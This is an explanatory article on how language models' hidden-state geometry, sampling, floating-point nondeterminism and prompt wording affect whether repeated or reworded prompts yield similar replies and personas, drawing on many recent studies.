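# Latent-space geometry and how language models respond to repeated and reworded prompts

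## What it means for a prompt to land in a region of latent space

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a latent space, which has several thousand dimensions. Latent-space geometry is the study of which texts lie near each other in such spaces, along which directions they differ, and how their points move as the model computes.

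This subject bears on whether a chatbot user who types nearly the same thing tomorrow will get the same persona, a recognisable and coherent pattern of self-description, attitudes and manner in a model's replies. Tomorrow's prompt is assumed to arrive in a fresh context, a new conversation with no earlier messages, stored memory or custom instructions. The answer depends partly on prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

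One possible geometric explanation for why a model shows the same character from one day to the next is that prompts with the same meaning land in the same region of latent space, and the model produces the same character from that region. To test this, we first need to define "land" and "region" in terms of what the model computes.

### From the prompt to the first word

Software first splits a prompt such as "Who are you today?" into tokens, the words and fragments in the model's vocabulary. This prompt might become five tokens, the last being the question mark. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the model then processes them. An embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each token, and the vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer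 perceptron, which works on each position separately.

A block adds its result to the vector that came in, so each token carries a running total up through the stack. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a single-author preprint, writes the step as

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ),

where xₗ holds the vectors of all the tokens at layer l and fₗ is the update that the next block computes from them. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Strictly speaking, then, every layer has its own latent space, the space in which that layer's hidden states lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers.

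Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier tokens. For every token, at every layer, the model computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which carries the content, and stores both in the KV cache. For a later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and mixes the values whose keys match best into that token's hidden state.

Only the final token has had access to the whole prompt. Its hidden state is the last-token state, and the one at the top of the stack yields the first word of the reply. The model normalises it and multiplies it by another matrix to get a score zᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities:

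pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature. A sampler draws one token from these probabilities. When T is near zero, it almost always draws the top-scoring token, and as T rises, it draws less likely tokens more often. The new token joins the text, and the stack runs again.

In a chat product, the provider's instructions usually come before the user's message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after it. The final token is then the same whatever the user typed, and only its hidden state varies with the prompt.

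### The entry point is many vectors

Just before the model produces its first word, the obvious candidate for where the prompt has landed is the last-token state at the final layer, since the first word depends only on that state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on it for this reason.

But the second word depends on more, because the model produces it by running the first word through the stack, and attention at every layer uses the keys and values of the prompt's tokens. Beckmann and Butlin count these links for Llama 3 70B. At token 101, 8 heads in each of 80 layers draw on 100 earlier positions. That makes 64,000 separate links, each carrying 128 numbers, or about eight million numbers for a single prediction.

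The entry point of a prompt is the full set of internal states that the prompt has produced just before the model writes the first token of its reply. Two prompts can produce similar states at the last token, for example when both make "Yes" the obvious first word, and still leave very different states in the cache for the model to use in the rest of the reply. Researchers usually reduce the entry point to one vector because single vectors are easy to compare. This is reasonable, but a persona shows over many sentences, and most of those sentences depend on the states that the single vector leaves out.

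### What "close" depends on

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in models of the standard design, with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one, so they don't land on exactly the same point. They also searched for exceptions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their collision threshold of one millionth.

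A region of latent space is a set of nearby hidden states, bounded by a stated distance or by ranges along stated directions. Saying that two prompts land in "the same place" can only mean that their hidden states are within some distance of each other, and anyone who makes the claim has to state that distance. The same distance does not carry over from one model to another. In the final layer, the closest pair of prompts was 0.620 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.020 apart in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft. A radius of 1 would therefore give some prompts neighbours in the Llama model but none in the Phi model.

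Whether two texts look like near neighbours can also depend on which layer is read. In Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side (2025)* found that the similarity of word states jumped sharply at the second layer and fell after it. Intermediate layers can also be better than the final one for reading meaning. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions (2026)* cites earlier work on 32 embedding tasks, which use one vector to represent a text, where intermediate layers often performed better. The paper also notes that training pushes the last-token state towards predicting the next token, so summarising the sentence is at best a by-product.

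Researchers must also choose which tokens to read. They can use the last token's hidden state, average the hidden states of all the tokens (mean pooling), or take the largest value in each dimension across tokens (max pooling). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations (2026)* explains that the last token's state can draw on the whole text, averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, and taking the maximum preserves that signal but is sensitive to outliers. Many other variants exist, and *PoolBench (2026)* compares 19.

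The choice between the last-token state and the average hardly matters for reading a text's sentiment. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions (2026)* compared the two in three models. Averaging improved the AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive text above a random negative one, by between 0.006 and 0.015, but no gain was statistically significant. The choice matters much more for predicting what comes next. When *Pool Me Wisely (2025)* had Llama3-8B continue simple children's stories, the right token was among the top ten predictions 90.6% of the time with the last-token state and 56.0% of the time with the average. Two prompts whose averages lie close together may therefore well share a topic and a tone, but this is weak evidence about how the replies will begin.

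Finally, there is the ruler. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it ignores their lengths, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) are at cosine distance zero although they lie about 20 apart. On real hidden states the two can tell different stories. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, passed 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The Euclidean distances between neighbouring last-token states grew with depth. The average cosine barely moved, because much of what changed was the length of the vectors. (Whether layers draw similar prompts together or push them apart is thus partly a question about the ruler.)

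Whether Euclidean or cosine measures work better can depend on the model. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning (2026)* used the movement of hidden states to tell correct answers from wrong ones. On the Qwen3 reasoning models, a Euclidean score worked well and its cosine counterparts did much worse, sometimes worse than chance. Cosine scores could match or beat the Euclidean score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

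### The shared direction

A small cosine distance between two prompts' vectors is often no evidence that the prompts have landed in the same region, because in many models nearly all vectors point in roughly the same direction.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, away from zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers (2024)* compared the average cosines between representations in real transformers with this kind of baseline and found them far higher. This property is called anisotropy, and *All Bark and No Bite (2021)* uses the usual definition, the expected cosine similarity of randomly sampled pairs of tokens. In the models it examined, a handful of "rogue" dimensions accounted for most of that similarity. Training may be part of the cause. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers? (2023)*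 recounts an explanation in which the updates for rare and unused tokens keep pointing the same way and make all the representations drift together.

A little algebra shows what the drift does to a measurement. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common part of length M, identical for all prompts, and an individual part of length s, at right angles to the common part and to everyone else's individual part. The cosine between any two states is then

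M² / (M² + s²).

This comes to 0.2 if the common part is half as long as the individual part, and 0.8 if it is twice as long. Schulte and Rügamer measured similar averages between last-token states of different prompts, around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B.

Suppose two wordings of one question are a cosine distance of 0.15 apart. In Pythia-6.9B, two arbitrary Wikipedia passages are about 0.2 apart on average, so the two wordings are only slightly closer than arbitrary passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, that average is about 0.8, so a distance of 0.15 is small.

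In a worse case, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, another single-author preprint, averaged the hidden states over all tokens and got cosines of about 1.000 for nearly all word pairs, including random ones. The first token's hidden state is so large that it dominates the average regardless of the text, and leaving it out fixed the problem. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports something similar for Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The same ten sentences, on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had a mean cosine of 0.9999 when read from the model's final state and 0.453 when averaged over tokens.

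A careful study uses two remedies. The first is to subtract the average state before measuring angles. *Ablating Archetypes (2026)* did this for the centres of clusters of hidden states in the small model Pythia-160m, and their mean cosine similarity fell from 0.362 to 0.002. The second is to report the distance between unrelated prompts alongside the distance between related ones. Unrelated prompts are a lenient comparison, though, because they differ in topic, length and format as well as in meaning. A stricter and more informative comparison uses a prompt with nearly the same words but a different request.

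### Clusters, regions, directions, attractors and basins

People use these words almost interchangeably, and the claims behind them need quite different evidence.

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest. Distances and a baseline are enough to show one. A region needs a boundary, preferably one that the researcher drew before looking at the results. A direction is a line along which some property varies. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from hidden states, can show that the information is there. Steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs, can give stronger evidence by showing that the model's behaviour depends on it. A persona claim can involve both a direction and a region. For example, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, find a direction that tracks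 how far a model is in its default assistant character, and keep the model within a range along it.

The terms "attractor" and "basin" describe movement. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process moves towards from many starting points, and its basin is the set of starting points from which the process ends there. To show that a group of states is an attractor, one has to move a state away from the group and see whether the process brings it back, because finding states close together at one moment does not show that the process draws them there.

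In a language model, the meaning of "attractor" also depends on which process is being described. *Chaos in reason (2026)* separates a vertical path, which follows one token's hidden state through the layers, from a horizontal path, which follows the newest token's state at a fixed layer as the reply grows. The classical vocabulary fits both badly. Farid notes that a model has between 6 and about 100 layers, so there is no long run in which a state could settle, and an "attractor" across layers can only be a finite-time version of the idea. During generation, the context grows with every token and never returns to an earlier state, so the term can apply only to the recent tokens. He also warns that metastable states can hold a process for a very long time without being attractors. He still lists the idea that some prompts lie in the basin of a repetition loop and others do not as conjecture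 in his table of which correspondences have been proved or measured.

Researchers have, however, run the displacement test across layers. *Transformer Dynamics (2025)* displaced hidden states partway through the model and tracked where they went. States displaced in the middle layers (7, 15 and 23) tended to return towards their usual path, while those displaced at layer 31, the penultimate layer, often ended up far from it. This return is attractor-like behaviour, but it depends on the layer at which the states are displaced.

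*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence so far, from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The researchers rotated a hidden state around a circle, passed every point on the circle through several layers, and recorded where the layers compressed the distance between neighbouring points and where they stretched it. Hidden states from natural text lay in compressed regions separated by stretched barriers. Artificial states with matching statistics had no such barriers, and after more layers the model processed them increasingly like natural ones.

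In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek each had their own basin. When the researchers pushed English states just far enough to land in the Chinese basin, the top-ranked next token was Chinese 69.1% of the time on held-out Wikipedia text, compared with 68.1% for the best fixed push and 59.2% for an untuned one. The advantage over the best fixed push was small, though it was larger on other web text (77.9% compared with 74.8%).

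This supports separate basins for states as different as English and Chinese, but it is much weaker evidence about two wordings of one request. Finlayson and colleagues, who call their work exploratory, expect more complicated results for very similar states, such as the same token in slightly different contexts. A basin may also be tiny. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers (2026)* simulated ten tokens under a simplified attention rule. Two opposite groups of tokens formed a stable state that withstood a small nudge, but a slightly larger one sent one group to the other side. A reworded prompt may therefore fall outside an attractor's basin even when the attractor is proven to exist.

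### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model had hidden states with only two coordinates, and answered "yes" when the second was positive and "no" when it was negative.

The states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are 0.2 apart and give opposite answers, while (1, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.5) are about 1.6 apart and give the same answer. Anyone who expected closer states to give the same answer and distant ones to differ would be wrong about both pairs. Cosine distance has the same problem, since it is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.77 for the second.

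The first coordinate accounts for most of the distance but does not affect the answer. Suppose it is also the shared direction, so that the average state over all prompts is (1, 0). Subtracting that average turns the three states into (0, 0.1), (0, −0.1) and (−0.8, 1.5). The first pair now points in exactly opposite directions, at cosine distance 2, while the second pair is at 0.12, so the angles now match the answers. The straight-line distances are still 0.2 and 1.6, because shifting every point by the same amount does not change the distances between them. With thousands of coordinates, nobody knows in advance which ones a given answer depends on, and subtracting the average may not work as well.

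Real models sample their words, so two states can be compared by their answer probabilities as well as by their most likely answers. Suppose the probability of "yes" rises smoothly with the second coordinate y, as 1/(1 + e^(−y)). Then (1, 0.1) gives "yes" 52% of the time and (1, −0.1) gives it 48% of the time, so their most likely answers differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. The distant state (0.2, 1.5) has the same most likely answer as (1, 0.1), but it gives "yes" 82% of the time. Whether nearby states behave alike therefore depends on whether behaviour means the most likely answer or the probabilities of all the answers.

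### Three questions in one

Getting the same character back tomorrow takes three separate things, and each can fail while the others hold.

Measurement can show whether similar prompts land close together for a given model, layer, choice of tokens and distance measure, provided there is a baseline. Cárdenas Piepereit compared twelve pairs of near-synonyms with chance pairs in four small models, leaving out the first token. Only in Mistral-7B were the synonyms reliably more alike than the chance pairs at every layer tested. The study was small and used single concepts rather than prompts, but it suggests that similar meaning may not guarantee closeness.

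The two-dimensional model shows that measuring distances between states can't establish whether closeness determines behaviour. Testing this requires having the language model reply from neighbouring states and comparing the replies, or deliberately shifting a state and observing what changes.

The entry point describes the model's state just before its first word, and every word it samples after that changes the state. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment (2026)* traced right and wrong answers back to the same starting state. The answers diverged at the first sampled token, so in those cases the starting state did not determine which answer the model gave. Lu and colleagues studied longer conversations and find that training ties models only loosely to their default character, and that some conversations, such as those with a distressed user, move them away from it.

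## One prompt run many times

Suppose a user sends one prompt to one model a thousand times, each time in a fresh context. No step in the calculation that turns a prompt into hidden states is random. If the tokens and the weights are identical, every run reaches the same entry point, apart from rounding, so the differences between the replies arise after that point or grow out of the rounding. (The tokens include the provider's instructions. If those mention today's date, tomorrow's prompt is already a different one.)

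The obvious source of variation is sampling, which is random at any temperature above zero. The draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, which repeats its draws if it starts from the same number, called a seed. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, that accepts a seed with each request and makes replies repeatable even above temperature zero. A seed alone doesn't guarantee the same reply, because the same draw can pick a different token if the probabilities have shifted slightly.

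### A thousand replies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. In theory, each prompt then has exactly one reply. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) using Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time.

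The thousand runs produced 80 different texts. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the replies diverged later, since the most common complete text appeared only 78 times. Two replies picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time.

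The first difference between the texts did not change any facts, since Queens is part of New York City. The company counted exact matches but did not measure how much the 80 texts differed in content.

It then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), with versions whose results do not depend on how many requests the server handles at once. All 1,000 replies were identical. The prompt, weights and temperature had not changed, so the variation in the first experiment came from the arithmetic.

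### Why the arithmetic varies

Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

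*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change in order between two runs of the same prompt to parallel computing, in which many threads work at once and their execution order can vary. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation but rejects it. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU, gave bit-for-bit identical results, and the usual calculation inside a language model contains no step whose result depends on which processor core finishes first.

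The company blames batch size instead. A server groups requests from many users into a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers on its own. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. The content of the other requests doesn't affect the reply because, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the differences come from how the server carries out a token's own sums.

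These rounding differences are tiny, and they change the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

The experiment covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its replies to a given question varied by about 9,190 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning first, the figures were 1.92 points and 119 tokens. Some of the gap in length arose because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the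 others only 2,048. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on this test disappeared in both models.

Rounding can also affect the hidden states. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and got different greedy outputs. They redid the last step, from the final hidden state to the token scores, in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the top two tokens had close scores. On one type of GPU, this raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points. At batch sizes of eight or more, the benefit disappeared because errors from earlier in the network dominated.

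Engineers can remove this variation too. *CoRun* (2026) processes each prompt separately, so that every run starts from an identical state, and then keeps the batch shape fixed while generating the reply. In tests on three large models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, the outputs were identical. But making outputs repeatable usually slows the model down. With Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, a job took 42 seconds instead of the default 26, and LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of 34.35%. Many uses neither need nor benefit from bit-for-bit repeatability, as *LLM-42* points out, so someone using an ordinary chatbot should expect both kinds of variation.

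### How one token changes the rest

When one run continues with "Queens" and another with "New", their KV caches differ from that token on. All later hidden states in the two runs are therefore computed from different preceding tokens, even where the runs produce the same words again.

The states from before the fork don't change, because no position attends to later ones. Both runs attend to the same prompt at every later step, which may be one reason replies that diverge early can still have a lot in common.

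Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for single tokens that change a reply's final answer in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They took greedy replies from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to 30 questions in each of seven tasks. At every token, they swapped in each alternative with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from it. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then tested for places where the distribution of answers changed abruptly.

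One question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to token 34, the most common answer among the continuations was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At that token, the greedy reply named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year, and the later continuations converged on her name. In a mathematics problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add a remark that the calculation did not need.

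At least one such change appeared in 63% of replies to a task about joining the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of replies to the mathematics and knowledge questions, 7% of the short stories, and none of the replies about coin flips. The stories had to close with one of two given endings, so the 7% is little evidence about whether their tone or voice changed.

Small chances of leaving the main path add up over a reply. Suppose a reply contains 20 choices, and each has a 5% chance of going another way. If the choices are independent, the share of runs that follow the main path throughout is

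0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Suppose a reply involves 20 choices, and a run has a 95% chance of staying on the main path at each one. About 64% of runs will leave the path somewhere. With 100 such choices, only 0.6% would follow it to the end. But if just two of the 20 choices affect the substance of the reply and the other 18 are between synonyms, about 90% of runs (0.95²) agree with the main path in substance, while only 36% agree with it word for word.

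Bigelow and colleagues made a similar estimate from their data, counting only swaps that greatly changed the distribution of answers. The average chance of reaching the end of a reply without such a swap was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. These figures need some caution because the paper's formula and plots are inconsistent. The formula subtracts the product of the risks from one, which would make the chance rise over the reply, but the plotted curves fall.

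Later work shows that a model's uncertainty about its next token is a poor guide to which choices matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is unsure whether to write "company" or "company's", which an uncertainty-based method wrongly counts as a fork. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one long chain of reasoning from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and samples 16 new completions from each line break to estimate the chance of a correct answer. An uncertainty measure picked out ten places as forks, but six of them came after that estimate had settled at 100%, where the model was only choosing between interchangeable wordings.

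Real forks seem to be rare. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes long stretches in which the distribution of outcomes stays steady or drifts slowly, separated by sharp changes that sometimes take a single token. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that hidden states partway through a chain of reasoning carry a good deal of information about how likely each later behaviour is. For a given sampler, then, the entry point fixes the probability of each possible reply, and whether repeated runs look alike depends on how the probability is spread across those replies.

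### Different words, similar replies

The odds can be spread widely over wordings and still narrowly over ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended queries from each of 25 models. They used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits the sampler to the likeliest tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. A separate embedding model then turned each finished reply into one vector, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarities between replies to the same query. (These vectors describe the finished texts. They are not the hidden states of the models that wrote them.)

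In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to one query was above 0.8. Replies paired at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Using min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.0 produced fewer near-duplicates, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got almost the same number from newer models. Across 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and 12 topics for metaphors, the average similarity within a model was 0.805. They dispute what it means, because replies to unrelated prompts are a lenient comparison, just as unrelated prompts are for hidden states. (Jiang and colleagues themselves call the random pairs a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.)

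A fairer comparison uses two replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. In the original study's own data, the median similarity of such pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, so two quite different answers can score that high. Some of the effect remains, because same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

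Comparing the ideas in the replies gives firmer evidence of repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues had another language model label what each of their 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the many less common comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver. Of the 617 replies that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. This repetition may not be specific to language models, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time and neither study has a human baseline.

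The evidence that style recurs is weaker, because the embedding scores hardly reflect it. Two replies by the same model to different prompts scored 0.111, and two by different models scored 0.109. The texts are more informative. Jiang and colleagues found the same phrases word for word in separate replies from one model, and also in replies from different models. In the newer data, 132 replies offered several metaphors to choose from instead of one, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. A model can repeat a habit like this in new wording, so its own style is one possible explanation for a voice that seems to recur.

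### The same prompt twice in one context

A user can also repeat a prompt by pasting it twice into one message, but that creates a longer prompt with a different entry point. The first copy has the same hidden states as it would alone, apart from rounding differences. Even the first token of the second copy can attend to the entire first copy.

Repeating the prompt within a single input can change a model's answers considerably. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none, though they used a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1). The largest gains came on tasks they had designed to show the effect. On one of these, which gives the model a list of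 50 names and then asks for the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with five improvements, one decline and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because such reasoning often begins by restating the request. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither improved nor harmed performance on three question-answering datasets. Leviathan and colleagues measured accuracy and left comparing the hidden states of the two copies to future work.

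## One question in many wordings

Sampling and rounding make replies differ even when the prompt is identical. Someone who asks for the same thing again will probably word it differently, which could make the replies differ more. The simplest way to test this is to reword a prompt, score the replies to each wording and compare the scores, without looking inside the model.

### Large swings from small changes of format

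Early results showed that changing a prompt's layout could greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of each prompt, such as the colon after "Passage", the capital letters or the spacing. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples and a new item to classify. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points across models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B.

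In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four labels would give 25%, so failing to understand the passages would not by itself explain the lower figure. With the colons in place, the model must have ranked a wrong label above the right one almost every time.

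The researchers also checked whether small edits have gradual effects. They built chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and looked at whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33% of chains, which is what chance would give, because two of the six possible orders of three different numbers rise or fall steadily.

The size of the effect depended on the scoring method. A single edit changed accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when a reply had to begin with exactly the expected text, but in only 11% when the scoring compared the probabilities of the permitted answers.

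### How scoring creates false failures

Both scoring methods can mark a correct answer wrong. The problem is more obvious with text matching. A common scoring rule for NarrativeQA, a standard test set of questions about stories, counts overlapping words, so the reply "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

A less obvious problem is that comparing probabilities can record an answer the model would not have written. The software reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D immediately after the prompt and records the highest as the model's choice. Suppose the model would have written "The answer is B". Nearly all the probability is then on "The", with perhaps 0.3% on A and 0.2% on B, so the software records A. A different template, one that ends in "Response:", might lead the model to start with the letter itself, and the software would then record B. The recorded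 answer changes even though the model would have given the same answer both times.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They ran six benchmarks on four open-weight models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each benchmark had twelve prompt templates, which varied the instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, the option labels and the requested answer format. The researchers scored the replies with rigid rules where such rules existed. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and having it decide whether the reply matched.

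On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation 0.005. The ranking of the four open-weight models also varied less between templates. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models the same way, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

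The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge, which can't be right. If twelve values span 0.17, their standard deviation is smallest when the other ten lie exactly in the middle, and even then it is

0.17/√24 ≈ 0.035,

seven times the reported 0.005. The deviation is the more credible of the two numbers, because using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same value.

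Rule-based scoring can also work if it treats equivalent answers as the same. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, the researchers used software that simplifies expressions before comparing them, and the rankings were about as stable as with the judge (0.959 and 0.965). Older models can be stable too. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the deviation from 0.14 to 0.018 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. Scoring therefore probably inflated some of the early swings, although Hua and colleagues did not rescore the 2023 experiment.

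Models may still differ in how sensitive they are to wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open-weight models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They found lower sensitivity in larger models, models with supervised fine-tuning, and dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Sensitivity was also lower when prompts included worked examples. But their measure tracks how combinations of input words contribute to a model's output score, so it can change even when the written answer stays the same.

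The rankings were less steady on the other multiple-choice benchmarks. For the same four open-weight models, the correlation under the judge was 0.74 on OpenbookQA and 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Including the three proprietary models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90, probably because they outperform the others under almost any template.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

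A small deviation in accuracy across wordings can't show that a model's individual answers are stable. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under one wording. Under another, it gets 20 of those wrong but 20 others right. Its accuracy is 60% both times, yet 40 answers have changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

To validate the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were all correct or all incorrect. With Gemma-2, the share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but 52% on GPQA Diamond. With GPT-4.1-mini, it was 88% on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, 68% on MATH and 66% on NarrativeQA.

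The researchers take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is too generous for GPQA Diamond, where almost half the questions changed outcome at least once. On the other hand, all twelve templates agreeing is a strict requirement, and someone who rewords a question once faces a smaller risk. An upper limit on that risk follows from Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that the paper also reports:

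κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Here, P is the share of pairs that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. With only two outcomes, Pₑ is at least one half, so the share of pairs that disagree, 1 − P, is at most (1 − κ)/2. The reported κ is 0.81 for all benchmarks together and 0.67 for GPQA Diamond. Two templates picked at random therefore disagree on at most about 9% of questions overall and 16% on GPQA Diamond.

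The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these changes, though rounding may explain a few. Some changes have causes other than wording, since several multiple-choice templates replaced lettered options with numbered ones, and the MATH templates came with different worked examples.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, on which even strong models did much worse under the least favourable wording of a request, which was often impossible to predict. But the worst of several noisy scores will look bad even if wording has no effect, so a fair test would also report the worst of several runs of one wording.

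### One kind of rewording at a time

The twelve templates varied several features at once. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases. Automatic filters then rejected any that broke the rule for their type, changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. Nine open-weight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BBQ, a test of social bias.

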